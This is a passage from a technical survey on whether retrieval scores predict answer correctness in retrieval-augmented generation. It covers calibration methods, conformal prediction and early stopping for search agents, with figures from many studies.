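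| Predictor | Information it uses | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|---|
| WIG | average of the top scores, minus a baseline | -0.06 to 0.10 |
| NQC | spread of the top scores | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| Bert-Ret | text of the question and passages | 0.21 to 0.50 |
| Internal Prober | the model's internal state, with and without passages | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Bert-Gen-2A | question, passages and both answers | 0.50 to 0.89 |

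The scores predict correctness about as poorly here as in Tian and colleagues' experiments. Reading the text improves the predictions a lot, and comparing the two answers improves them even more. For example, Bert-Gen-2A can detect that the answer changed to a name that appears in the passages. This method takes a lot of computation because the language model has to write both answers first.

Internal Prober runs the question through the language model twice, once with the passages and once without, and uses the model's internal state to predict how good each answer would be before the model writes anything. This cuts the number of generated tokens by 82% to 95%. Developers who use a closed model through an API can't apply it, because it requires access to that internal state.

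The 0.89 is inflated because the test measures answer quality by the cosine similarity between the answer and a reference answer, so correctness is itself a similarity score. When quality is instead judged by whether the reference answer logically implies the model's answer, Bert-Gen-2A's results range from 0.50 to 0.70. The last three predictors were also trained on 24,000 questions from the same dataset as the test. They might do considerably worse on a company's own documents, since GeneralQPP did much worse on unseen domains.

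Dado and colleagues then used the predictions to choose between the two answers. They had GPT-4o grade the results for Falcon with BM25:

| Policy | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use passages | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| Always use passages | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.764 |
| Follow Internal Prober | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.782 |
| Perfect choice for every question | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.821 |

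Even this far better predictor achieved less than a third of the possible improvement, and less than a tenth on HotpotQA. The gains were generally smaller with E5 than with BM25, which retrieves more distracting passages. Bert-Ret, which reads only the question and passages, often gave no improvement with E5. In text completion, by contrast, retrieval-based predictors were good enough for the same kind of decision.

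### AB-RAG

AB-RAG is a method that combines the model's certainty with retrieval signals and needs no training. As Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, describes it, the system goes through these steps:

1. It retrieves five passages and has the model answer.
2. It computes a confidence value for the answer.
3. If the confidence is at least 0.6, it returns the answer.
4. If not, it takes five more passages from the ranked list and tries again, for up to three rounds.

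The confidence is a weighted sum of three signals:

$$\text{confidence} = 0.7\,S_1 + 0.05\,S_2 + 0.25\,S_3$$

S₁ is the model's certainty. For open models, it can be the average probability of the answer's tokens. Many closed models don't provide those probabilities, so AB-RAG samples the answer three times and uses the share that agree with the most common answer. S₂ is the similarity between the answer's embedding and the evidence's embedding. S₃ is the spread of the reranker's scores.

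Kamthan tested each signal on 200 questions per row. The table gives AUROC for correct answers.

| Model and dataset | Certainty (S₁) | Answer–evidence similarity (S₂) | Score spread (S₃) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, HotpotQA | 0.607 | 0.517 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| Llama 3B, HotpotQA | 0.651 | 0.568 | 0.550 | 0.644 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.769 | 0.353 | 0.572 | 0.682 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.776 | 0.374 | 0.594 | 0.733 |

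In every row, the model's certainty alone does better than the combination. With Claude Haiku, answer–evidence similarity is worse than guessing. Kamthan says this is because comparing a two-word answer with a hundred-word passage mostly measures the difference in length and detail.

The spread of the scores is hard to interpret. Kamthan first subtracted it, assuming that a wide spread meant an uncertain retriever, but reversed the sign after finding that this did worse than chance. The reversed version still predicts in the wrong direction for Qwen, as NQC did with MonoT5 in Tian and colleagues' test. The calculation also discards useful information about how far apart the scores were, because the code first rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Scores of 0.84, 0.74, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.69 then get a spread of 0.123, while the nearly flat scores 0.84, 0.835,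 0.83, 0.83 and 0.825 get 0.116.

With the published weights, the retrieval scores can't even affect when the system stops, if it measures certainty by sampling. When two of the three samples agree, S₁ contributes 0.47. The other signals can add at most 0.05 and 0.06, which leaves the total below 0.6. When all three agree, S₁ alone contributes 0.7. The rule therefore amounts to accepting an answer if the model gives it three times in a row. (One confidence value in the paper, 0.83, is slightly higher than these weights allow, so some of the runs may have used other settings.)

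This rule separates correct from incorrect answers fairly well. For Claude Haiku on TriviaQA, 57.6% of the 139 high-confidence answers exactly matched the reference, compared with none of the 61 low-confidence ones. The rule flagged about half of the 120 answers that didn't match and none that did. It is much better for identifying answers to doubt than answers to trust, since more than 40% of the high-confidence answers were also marked wrong.

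Some of the answers marked wrong were essentially correct, because exact matching rejects "Wichita, Kansas" when the reference is "Wichita". Wording could also exaggerate the separation between correct and incorrect answers. If a model phrases the same answer differently each time, its answers will count as inconsistent and will also fail to match the reference.

Sampling three times also triples the number of model calls. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to predict how useful each passage is to a particular language model. It predicted whether answers were correct at least as well as sampling methods that require more computation.

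### Longer answers, private documents and newer models

Almost all of this evidence concerns short factual questions about Wikipedia. For longer answers, researchers often count nuggets, the separate facts a good answer should contain. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) finds that the number of nuggets in the retrieved passages reliably predicts how many the answer covers, although the link can be weaker in more complex or iterative systems. But counting nuggets requires a list of the right facts, which an agent doesn't have while it is working.

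*Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues, 2026) tested predictors that need no such list. For each of 56 questions, GPT-4o wrote 30 versions of the query, and a model answered from the top five passages for each version. The version with the best search results often didn't lead to the best answer, but the predictors could pick versions that gave better answers than the original query. Simple predictors that used only the query often worked as well as those that used the search results. A predictor can therefore help choose among searches without indicating whether the resulting answer is correct.

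Scores may predict correctness better for private documents, where the model can't answer from memory. A signal that identified sufficient contexts perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.87 for correctness, compared with 0.72 in the earlier example. This calculation uses Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rates on the hand-labeled questions that depend on the context, and assumes that half of the contexts are sufficient. The 0.87 is an upper limit, and a real similarity score would still fall far below it.

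A newer embedding model doesn't seem to make the scores much more informative. *Your Retriever Already Knows* (Veselý, Průšek and Franc, 2026) tested older sets of score features on ViDoRe with a recent model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. The test measured how well the features predicted whether a search succeeded, leaving out any later errors by the language model. The top score alone reached an average AUROC of 0.593, compared with 0.643 for four features from Tian and colleagues' study and 0.714 for six from the text-completion study.

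The effect of a newer language model is less clear. A stronger model knows more public facts, which should weaken the link between retrieval scores and correct answers, while the model's certainty may become more informative. In Kamthan's tests on HotpotQA, the AUROC of certainty rose from 0.607 for the smallest model to 0.769 for Claude Haiku. However, Kamthan measured certainty from token probabilities for the smallest model and by sampling for the others, so model strength may not be the only cause of the rise.

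Direct tests with the leading models of 2026 are lacking. The closest model in these studies of correctness prediction is Claude Haiku. *RAGStress* (2026) includes Claude Opus 4.6 but doesn't test correctness prediction. It measures how accurately five models answer multiple-choice questions when given passages from deliberately corrupted collections, for example ones with changed facts, contradictions or wrong numbers.

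## Can scores be recalibrated into probabilities?

A developer can usually turn retrieval scores into reasonable probabilities with a few thousand labeled examples. But if a score barely separates good results from bad ones, an accurate conversion gives nearly every result a probability close to the average success rate. The conversion can also become inaccurate when the questions or documents change.

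### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Recalibration leaves the retriever as it is and adds a formula that translates each score into a probability. To fit the formula, a developer collects query-passage pairs with their scores and has people label each passage as relevant or irrelevant. *PoTAS* (2026), which deals with merging results from different embedding systems, describes two standard methods. Platt scaling passes the score s through an S-shaped curve:

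$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha s + \gamma)}}$$

Here α sets how steep the curve is and γ moves it left or right. If fitting gave α = 20 and γ = -16, the woodchuck policy's score of 0.85 would become 73%, and the transport guidelines' 0.75 would become 27%.

The fitting procedure chooses α and γ to minimize the total penalty. The penalty is −ln p for a relevant passage and −ln(1 − p) for an irrelevant one, so a probability of 73% gives a penalty of 0.31 if the passage is relevant and 1.31 if it isn't. Unlike the usual training loss for retrievers, this penalty determines the overall level of the scores.

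Isotonic regression doesn't assume an S-shape. It assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It starts with the lowest score and works upward, and whenever a group of results has a lower success rate than the group below it, it merges the two. For the ten queries in the table that introduced AUROC, this produces four steps:

| Scores | Correct answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
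| 0.71 to 0.75 | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| 0.77 to 0.81 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 0.83 to 0.85 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| 0.87 to 0.89 | 2 of 2 | 100% |

The 100% figure is based on two answers, which is too few to be reliable. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which calibrates language models' confidence rather than retrieval scores, reports that isotonic regression was unstable on small calibration sets and that Platt scaling worked best. With enough data, the choice of method may hardly matter. In the *PoTAS* experiments, the program converted the top scores from two systems into probabilities and picked the higher probability. Isotonic regression averaged 0.634 and Platt scaling 0.632.

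The labels determine what the probability means. The ten queries are labeled by whether the answer was correct, so the table estimates the chance of a correct answer. Labels for whether a passage was relevant would instead give the chance that a passage is relevant.

### Putting cosines on a human scale

Tacheny, who studied what a cosine of 0.8 means, also tried recalibrating the scores. Tacheny fitted a separate increasing curve for each of the six embedding models, using 5,749 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The curve converts a cosine into the average rating people would give such a pair. Platt's S-curve, isotonic regression and a more flexible three-parameter curve all gave similar results.

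The conversion worked well on new pairs from the same benchmark. At a cutoff of 0.8, the share of accepted pairs that people considered very similar rose from 29–73%, depending on the model, to 79–86%. The average difference between two models' scores for the same pair fell from 0.181 to less than 0.08. Some difference remained because the models sometimes rank two pairs in opposite orders, and an increasing curve can't change a model's ranking.

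Tacheny then applied the same curves to two other datasets, SICK-R and STR-2022, whose annotators had followed different instructions. The table gives the expected calibration error before and after conversion with the S-curve.

| Model | Same benchmark | SICK-R | STR-2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.087 → 0.018 | 0.056 → 0.086 | 0.031 → 0.125 |
| all-MiniLM | 0.084 → 0.025 | 0.051 → 0.088 | 0.046 → 0.137 |
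| all-mpnet | 0.042 → 0.039 | 0.041 → 0.111 | 0.046 → 0.140 |
| bge-base | 0.220 → 0.025 | 0.117 → 0.096 | 0.159 → 0.115 |
| e5-base | 0.354 → 0.016 | 0.252 → 0.099 | 0.340 → 0.140 |
| gte-base | 0.359 → 0.021 | 0.262 → 0.072 | 0.357 → 0.083 |

For the first three models, the converted scores were worse than the raw ones on both datasets. The conversion helped the other three, but their errors were still several times larger than on the original benchmark. For all six models, the converted scores were too low on average. One possible reason is that the original annotators judged whether two sentences mean the same thing, while the annotators of these two datasets judged whether they are related, which is a looser standard. The sentences also differed, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

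The models' scores did remain comparable with each other, because the change in instructions shifted them all in the same direction. A company could therefore use this method to replace its embedding model without choosing a new cutoff from scratch, but it would still need its own labels to learn what the cutoff means for its documents. High cutoffs can also fail. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the S-curve's converted scores never reach 1, and a cutoff of 0.9 on those scores accepted no pairs.

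A formula that converts scores into probabilities can also become inaccurate when the overall success rate changes. Suppose a score corresponds to a 75% chance of success when 40% of all searches succeed. If the success rate drops to 20% but the distribution of scores within successful searches and within failed searches stays the same, that score now corresponds to a 53% chance, while the old formula still returns 75%.

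### Why recalibration doesn't improve AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and Platt scaling keeps that order because it fits an increasing curve. *CaliPPer* (2026), a study of models that predict molecular binding, notes that Platt scaling therefore can't change AUROC. Isotonic regression can change it slightly by turning different scores into ties, but it never reverses their order.

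A simple model shows what this means for the probabilities. Suppose 40% of answers are correct, and the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width. If z is a score's distance from the midpoint between the two averages, in standard deviations, the perfectly calibrated probability p satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} + d\,z, \qquad d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

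where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and d is the distance between the averages. The table gives the probability one standard deviation below and above the midpoint. The last column gives the share of answers with a probability of at least 80%.

| AUROC | One below | One above | Answers at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 36% | 44% | practically none |
| 0.593 | 32% | 48% | practically none |
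| 0.706 | 24% | 59% | about 1% |
| 0.856 | 13% | 75% | about 15% |

The second row is the AUROC of the top score on ViDoRe, and the last two are those of GeneralQPP without and with labeled queries from the same domain. Those figures measured whether searches succeeded, not whether answers were correct. If an agent may act only on answers that are at least 80% likely to be correct, a perfectly calibrated top score would almost never let it act. Not acting would be the right decision because the score provides so little information, but calibration would not make the agent more useful.

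To improve the ranking, a method needs information beyond the score. In the earlier example, one query has a right passage at 0.82 and a wrong one at 0.72, and the other has a right passage at 0.62 and a wrong one at 0.52. Isotonic regression gives both 0.62 and 0.72 a probability of 50%, although one passage is right and the other wrong. Subtracting each query's average score first would separate all the right passages from the wrong ones. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) uses a similar idea to judge candidate answers. Its calibration formula includes each score's rank within its group, its distance from the group's average and the group's highest score. Such relative measures have a weakness in retrieval, because some passage always ranks first even when none contains the answer.

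Tae and Lee (2026), in *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection*, studied systems that give each search result a relevance label, such as "exact match" or "irrelevant", and a confidence value. Even after calibration, labels with the same confidence can differ greatly in how often they are correct. On one set of Amazon product searches, the gap between the most and least reliable labels at similar confidence averaged about 61 percentage points.

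The method fits a separate increasing curve for each label. This changes how the labels rank by estimated reliability, but not the labels themselves. The table shows averages over six datasets when a system keeps the top-ranked half of its labels and sends the rest for review.

| Ranking based on | Accuracy of the half it keeps |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 72.8% |
| Confidence, one new curve for all labels | 72.8% |
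| Confidence, shifted by a constant for each label | 77.7% |
| Confidence, separate curve for each label | 78.0% |

The single new curve made the probabilities more accurate but didn't change which labels the system kept. Nearly all the improvement came from taking the label into account, even with a simple constant. But on a set of scientific documents, where the labels differed much less in reliability, the method was slightly worse than plain confidence at picking the best half.

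### Measuring the ranker's own uncertainty

The ranking model itself can also provide extra information. *Not All Relevance Scores are Equal* (Cohen, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to estimate the uncertainty in neural rankers' scores. It used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network, normally only during training. Cohen and colleagues left it on while the model scored passages, so the same query and passage got a slightly different score each time. After 150 runs, each passage had a range of scores, and a wide range suggests that the score is uncertain.

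Running a whole model 150 times would be far too slow for search. The researchers therefore applied dropout only to the last layers, so the rest of the network ran just once. On average, these scores ranked passages about as well as ordinary scores.

They also argued that ordinary calibration error doesn't suit rankers, because the scores of different queries aren't on the same scale. Their alternative compares two passages for the same query. If the model gives an 80% chance that passage A should rank above passage B, that should be the right order in 80% of such cases. On a set of 43 web queries, dropout reduced this error for one small BERT model from 0.703 to 0.465. On a news collection that the model hadn't trained on, it reduced the error from 0.493 to 0.396. For an older type of ranker, the error on the news collection rose slightly, from 0.256 to 0.264.

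These errors are still large, and the measure doesn't test whether either passage is relevant, so a model could be perfectly calibrated by it and still give no sign that a search had failed. The BERT models' uncertainty estimates were also lowest for the passages they scored highest, so much of this information may already be in the scores.

However, the estimates were useful for ranking. Cohen and colleagues reranked passages by the average of only their highest or only their lowest scores, and both versions improved ranking quality by a few percent. They also added the score ranges to the input of a program that sets the cutoff for a list of results. For the older ranker on the web queries, this raised the program's performance from 75.3% to 86.4% of the best possible result.

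### Models that return a relevance probability

A developer can also ask a model directly for the probability that a passage is relevant, instead of converting a similarity score. TypeSafe released Jev, the first of a group of "decision models", in September 2026. These models take a question about a text and return a probability for each possible answer, without generating text. OpenAI's Decisions offers a similar service.

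Tatar and Şener used OpenAI and Jev as rerankers on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific documents with 300 claims as queries. BGE-M3 retrieved 50 documents for each claim, and each service then estimated the probability that a document was relevant. Ranking quality (nDCG@10) rose from 0.641 with BGE-M3 alone to 0.754 with OpenAI and 0.780 with Jev. Reranking cost less than a third of a cent per claim but typically took three to five seconds, while the original search took less than a tenth of a second. The delay would add up for an agent that runs dozens of searches.

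The study didn't test whether the probabilities were accurate, but OpenAI returned a probability of exactly zero for 78% of the documents, which gives some reason to doubt them. Taken literally, a zero means that the document can't be relevant. Recalibration can replace the zeros with a higher probability, but it must give the same one to every document that scored zero.

*Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later tested the probabilities from Jev and several other models against human judgments of web passages. A passage counted as relevant only if it contained at least some answer to the query, which is closer to sufficiency than to being on topic. None of the models was well calibrated. Of the passages Jev scored above 0.9, only 66% were relevant.

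The researchers then fitted a version of Platt scaling:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

where p is the original probability and p′ is the corrected one. With a = 1 and b = -1.5, for example, 90% would become 67% and 50% would become 18%. They fitted a and b on 2,257 passages from a 2019 competition and applied them unchanged to passages from 2021, which came from a different collection. The correction still removed much of the error. That is encouraging, although both sets consist of web search queries that annotators judged on the same scale. Tacheny's curves failed when the annotation instructions changed.

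Calibrated probabilities also make it possible to choose how many passages to give a language model. The aim is to include the relevant passages without adding too many irrelevant ones, a balance that researchers measure with F1. A simple estimate for the first k passages is

$$F_1 \approx \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i}{k + \sum_{\text{all}} p_i}$$

Zhuang and colleagues used Jev's corrected probabilities to estimate the F1 of each possible cutoff, then chose the cutoff with the highest estimate for each query. For example, if four passages have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimated F1 is 0.58 for keeping the top one, 0.83 for two, 0.78 for three and 0.69 for all four, so the method keeps two. The average F1 was 0.638, compared with 0.506 for always keeping ten passages and 0.630 for a fixed threshold they tuned on the 2019 data.

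The wording of the question in the prompt can also affect calibration. *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) compared decision models with ordinary rerankers built from the same language models. When the question was whether a passage answers the query, decision models with at least 4 billion parameters were better calibrated than the published rerankers. With a looser question, which also counted information that "directly addresses" the query, this advantage disappeared, although the ranking hardly changed. A developer who edits the question may therefore need to recalibrate the scores.

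They also found that good calibration doesn't make up for poor ranking. Among models with up to 9 billion parameters, the rerankers ranked passages better than the decision models every time. When each model kept the passages it scored at 0.5 or higher, the rerankers kept the better passages. Zhuang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After correction, Jev's probabilities were more accurate than those of the ordinary rerankers, mainly because Jev was better at separating relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

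### Conformal prediction

Some applications need a cutoff with a known error rate more than a probability for every passage. Conformal prediction provides one without assuming bell curves or any other shape for the scores. *CAS* (2026), which applies the method to agents' searches, sets out the general recipe. To keep about 90% of correct passages, a developer could apply it like this:

1. Collect passages that people have confirmed as correct for their queries, for example 99 of them, and record their retrieval scores. These form the calibration set.
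2. For each passage, compute how unusual its score is for a correct passage. If scores run from 0 to 1, this can simply be 1 − s.
3. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is the number of passages and α is the error rate. With 99 passages and an error rate of 10%, that is position 90.
4. If the 90th value is 0.28, keep every new passage that scores at least 0.72.

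If a new correct passage comes from the same source as the 99 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 are sorted by score. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90 and so passing the cutoff.

That argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new example in with the old ones doesn't change the probabilities. This assumption holds if a developer draws the calibration queries at random from the same stream as future queries. It can fail if users start asking about a new product or the company replaces its embedding model.

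Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is the share of correct passages that the filter keeps, not the share of kept passages that are correct. With an AUROC of 0.60, such a cutoff also keeps about 82% of incorrect passages. If one passage in ten is correct before filtering, only about 11% of the kept passages are correct.

The guarantee also holds only on average across queries. If 80% of queries are easy and the filter keeps 97.5% of their correct passages, it can keep only 60% for the remaining queries and still reach 90% overall. An agent that mostly handles harder queries would lose correct passages much more often than the developer expected.

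### Testing the guarantees

The method works as intended when the calibration data match the test data. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) used it to filter passages by embedding similarity or by a language model's score. Both versions met their targets at every error rate tested, from 5% to 40%, and filtering didn't make the answers less accurate.

Geissler and colleagues show that the assumption can fail in the search itself. Their filtering threshold, which backfired on two sets of financial questions, came from conformal prediction with a 10% error rate, so they expected at least one passage to meet it for about 90% of questions. On most datasets, between 89% and 98% of questions had such a passage, but on the two financial sets only 61% and 76% did.

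BM25 often failed to place a correct financial passage in its top ten. The calibration set contains only correct passages that the search found, so it doesn't represent the missed ones, and the filter can't recover them. On a third dataset, the figure was 83%, and filtering lowered the share of consistent answers from 78.4% to 69.2%. A developer can compute this figure on labeled questions before using the filter, and a value well below the target is a good reason not to use it.

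Geissler and colleagues at one point misread the guarantee in the way described above, as a 90% chance that a passage above the cutoff comes from the right source. Their procedure guarantees only that most correct passages pass the cutoff.

A second stage of their system uses a small classifier to predict whether the model's answer is consistent with the passages. The classifier is trained on the model's attention to each passage, which is how strongly the model draws on that passage as it writes. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.77 on the kinds of questions it was trained on and did worse on others. A version that also included attention to the question and instructions reached 0.82, but the researchers recommend the first version because the second may have learned which subjects are difficult, such as finance, rather than whether the passages support the answer.

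*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) builds separate sets of passages that support a claim and passages that contradict it. When the test claims differed from the calibration claims, the rate at which the sets contained the right evidence fell up to 12.7 percentage points below the target. Even when the sets met the target, the verdict on the claim could be wrong, because it depended on how well the scoring model distinguished support from contradiction.

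Other systems apply conformal prediction to the answer rather than the passages. A program splits the answer into claims, scores each claim against the retrieved text and deletes those below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using answers whose claims have already been checked. The goal is for every remaining claim to be true on 90% of questions.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this approach on biographies, mathematics problems and Google questions. They gave the models suitable reference material every time, so poor retrieval couldn't cause the failures. An empty answer counted as a success because it contained no false claims. At strict settings, the filter often met its target by deleting so much that the answer was no longer useful.

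The guarantee also failed when the calibration data didn't match the answers being checked. When the researchers set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a small Qwen model, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Upgrading an agent's language model while keeping the old threshold could cause the same problem.

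In another test, the researchers replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply as the number of false claims grew. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee, but it made the threshold so strict that many more answers came out empty. A developer would also have to know roughly how many false claims to expect.

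## Do the predictions hold when an agent searches several times?

Retrieval scores still predict the quality of the final answer when an agent searches several times, but only weakly, much as they do with a single search. The agent also writes its own queries, which adds a kind of failure that the scores don't detect. Passages can score high because they match the agent's query, even if that query was wrong for the user's question.

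### A good match for the wrong query

*Am I on the Right Track?* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who entered "chris cornell she's going to change the world". The user wanted to know which Chris Cornell song has that lyric, and the answer is "Can't Change Me". The agent mistook the lyric for a title and searched three times.

| Agent's query | Top score | What the search found |
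|---|---|---|
| chris cornell She's Going to Change the World | 0.8370 | Cornell's biography |
| She's Going to Change the World | 0.7870 | passages about social entrepreneurs |
| who sang She's Going to Change the World | 0.8511 | "Change the World", a hit for Eric Clapton |

The agent answered "Eric Clapton", which was wrong. Its third search had the highest score, although the query no longer mentioned Cornell. The score correctly measured similarity, because a passage about who recorded "Change the World" closely matches that query. But a program that relied on the highest-scoring search would have relied on the one that led to the wrong answer.

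All three scores were lower than those in the paper's example of a success, a question about Villanova's last basketball championship, where both searches scored about 0.93. A cutoff of 0.9 would have separated these two cases, but two hand-picked examples are no basis for choosing a cutoff.

Drifting queries can also miss evidence. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of how well agents find papers that could inspire new research, the first search found about two-thirds of the right papers that an agent saw. In one case, the follow-up searches narrowed to a subtopic and missed papers that the original query would have found. Retrievers may also handle agents' queries less well than people's. *Agentic-R* (2026) suggests this as one reason why retrievers built for RAG, which are trained on users' questions, don't consistently beat general-purpose ones in agentic search.

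### What the first search predicts

Tian and colleagues tested two agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher. Both are versions of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to search. The agents answered the same 3,610 Natural Questions as in the single-search experiments and received three passages per search. The researchers compared the predictors' scores for the first query with the quality of the final answer. The table gives Spearman's ρ with E5 as the retriever, next to the single-search results.

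| Predictor | Single search, Llama-3-8B | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| NQC | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Dense-QPP (volume) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| A-Pair-Ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The predictions are about as good for Search-R1 as for a single search. For R1-Searcher, the best result with any retriever was 0.17, from the top score after reranking with MonoT5.

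Tian and colleagues suggest that Search-R1 makes better use of what it retrieves, so bad results harm its answers more. Its answers were better, with an average word-overlap grade of 0.57 compared with R1-Searcher's 0.37. Search-R1 had also trained on Natural Questions and R1-Searcher hadn't, so a developer whose agent faces unfamiliar questions may see results closer to those in the right-hand column.

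These correlations use only the scores from the first query. Search-R1 averaged two searches per question with E5, and combining the scores from all the searches might work better.

### Do harder questions explain the pattern?

In the same experiments, predicted quality fell on average from the first search to the fifth with nearly every predictor. Runs with more searches also tended to end in worse answers. The correlation (ρ) between the number of searches and answer quality was between -0.28 and -0.32 for Search-R1, and between -0.11 and -0.19 for R1-Searcher.

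Question difficulty could explain all of this. A hard question may have no closely matching passage, so the first search scores low, the agent keeps searching, and its answer is still wrong. The average score for later searches then falls because only the hard questions remain. Suppose 70 easy questions score 0.90 and need one search, while 30 hard ones score 0.80 on every search. The average falls from 0.87 for the first search to 0.80 for the second, although no question's score has changed. Tian and colleagues favor an explanation like this, but they also suspect that poor results from later searches confuse the model.

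A better test keeps the questions the same and varies the number of searches. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) did this with Search-R1 on 200 HotpotQA questions by making the model answer from what it had found so far. Extra searches helped on average. Accuracy rose from 18.5% without searching to 34% after one search, 43% after two, 46% after three and 47% after four. On 10 of the 200 questions, searching further made the model lose a right answer it had already reached. This is too rare to be the main reason why long runs end badly.

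*AutoSearch* (2026) had a larger Qwen model make a fixed number of searches. Accuracy on Natural Questions was close to its best after one search. On Bamboogle, a set of more complex questions, accuracy improved with up to three searches and fell with more. So the best number of searches depends on the question.

Comparisons that don't control for difficulty are hard to interpret. *QREF* (2026) reports that runs with at least one ineffective batch of queries were right 6.2% of the time, compared with 26.8% for runs with none. But hard questions produce more failed queries, and a longer run has more chances to include one. Comparisons between agents give conflicting results. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the most accurate agent made a median of 14 searches per question and the least accurate made 33. In *SciExplore* (2026), which tested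 scientific tasks, the systems that searched more were more accurate.

Later searches also find less, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation for the falling predictions. *ITER* (2026) analyzes 26,482 runs by a research agent that received ten documents per search. The second search returned an average of 7.6 documents the agent hadn't seen, the third returned 6.6, and searches from the eighth onward returned 3.9. Similarity scores can't reveal this waste, because an agent that repeats a query gets the same passages with the same high scores. Search-R1 repeated a query on 262 of the 3,610 questions.

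Question difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between scores and answers either, because Arabzadeh and colleagues' predictors could help choose among queries for the same question.

A low first score is a warning that the answer may be wrong, even if the score is low only because the question is hard. The cause matters much more for deciding when to stop searching, because if hard questions cause long runs, cutting every long run short will make the answers worse.

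### Forcing an answer after every search

In a follow-up, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured what each search contributes. After every search, their program inserts the marker that normally begins the final answer, which makes the model answer immediately. The program records this answer and then lets the original run continue as if nothing had happened. If P is the quality of the forced answer, the utility of search i is

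$$U_i = P_i - P_{i-1}$$

For example, if the forced answers score 0, 0, 1 and 1, with the first given before any search, only the second search was useful. The researchers ran Search-R1 and R1-Searcher on HotpotQA and two other sets of questions that require combining facts. Most searches had a utility of about zero. When an agent's answer improved, it usually did so after an early search.

They then tried to predict the quality and utility of each forced answer without knowing the correct answer. They used three groups of signals:

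- Signals from the current search include NQC and two measures of how close together the retrieved passages are.
- Signals of change compare the current results and reasoning with those of the previous search.
- Signals of alignment compare the current results with those for the user's original question, and the current reasoning with the agent's initial reasoning.

The alignment signals address the Chris Cornell problem, because a search for "who sang She's Going to Change the World" would probably return few of the same results as a search for the original question.

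For each group, the researchers also trained a small language model to predict quality from the text itself. Finally, they tested the probability that the agent assigned to its forced answer. A small neural network combined the signals. The table shows Pearson's r for Search-R1, using only signals from the current step.

| Signals | Answer quality | Utility of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval predictors for the current search | 0.323 | not reported |
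| All three groups, without the trained text models | 0.343 | 0.201 |
| Trained text models | 0.418 | 0.295 |
| Both of the above | 0.422 | 0.299 |
| Both, plus the forced answer's probability | 0.438 | 0.308 |

The best correlation with answer quality is 0.438, which explains about a fifth of the variation. Retrieval predictors alone do fairly well, at 0.323, and adding signals from the two previous steps raises this to 0.351. But they add almost nothing to models that read the text. Combined with all the other simple signals, they raise those models' correlation only from 0.418 to 0.422. For R1-Searcher, the simple signals are much weaker, at 0.222, and the best correlation is 0.401.

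The 0.323 isn't directly comparable with the 0.25 from the 2025 study. It covers every search and comes from a trained network that combines several predictors to predict the answer the agent would give at that moment. The follow-up also doesn't report how well NQC, or any other measure based on raw scores, performs by itself.

### Stopping early

Tian and colleagues used these predictions to stop Search-R1 before it would have stopped on its own. Their rule sets one threshold for predicted quality and another for predicted utility:

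1. If both are high, the program stops and returns the current answer.
2. If both are low but an earlier step had high predicted quality, the program stops and returns the answer from the earliest such step.
3. Otherwise, the agent continues.

With thresholds of 0.3 for quality and 0.2 for utility, the average number of searches fell 11%, from 3.21 to 2.86, and the agent kept 97.6% of its answer quality. With the utility threshold raised to 0.3, the agent kept 98.5% but made 0.06 more searches on average. Stopping every run after the same number of searches lowered quality sharply, which again suggests that the extra searches in long runs are often useful.

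Much larger savings should be possible. In Luo's 200 questions, 27% of Search-R1's searches came when it could already answer correctly, and skipping them would not have lost any correct answers. But Luo's method, a small language model trained to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, saved only 3.7% of searches on 800 new questions, and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%.

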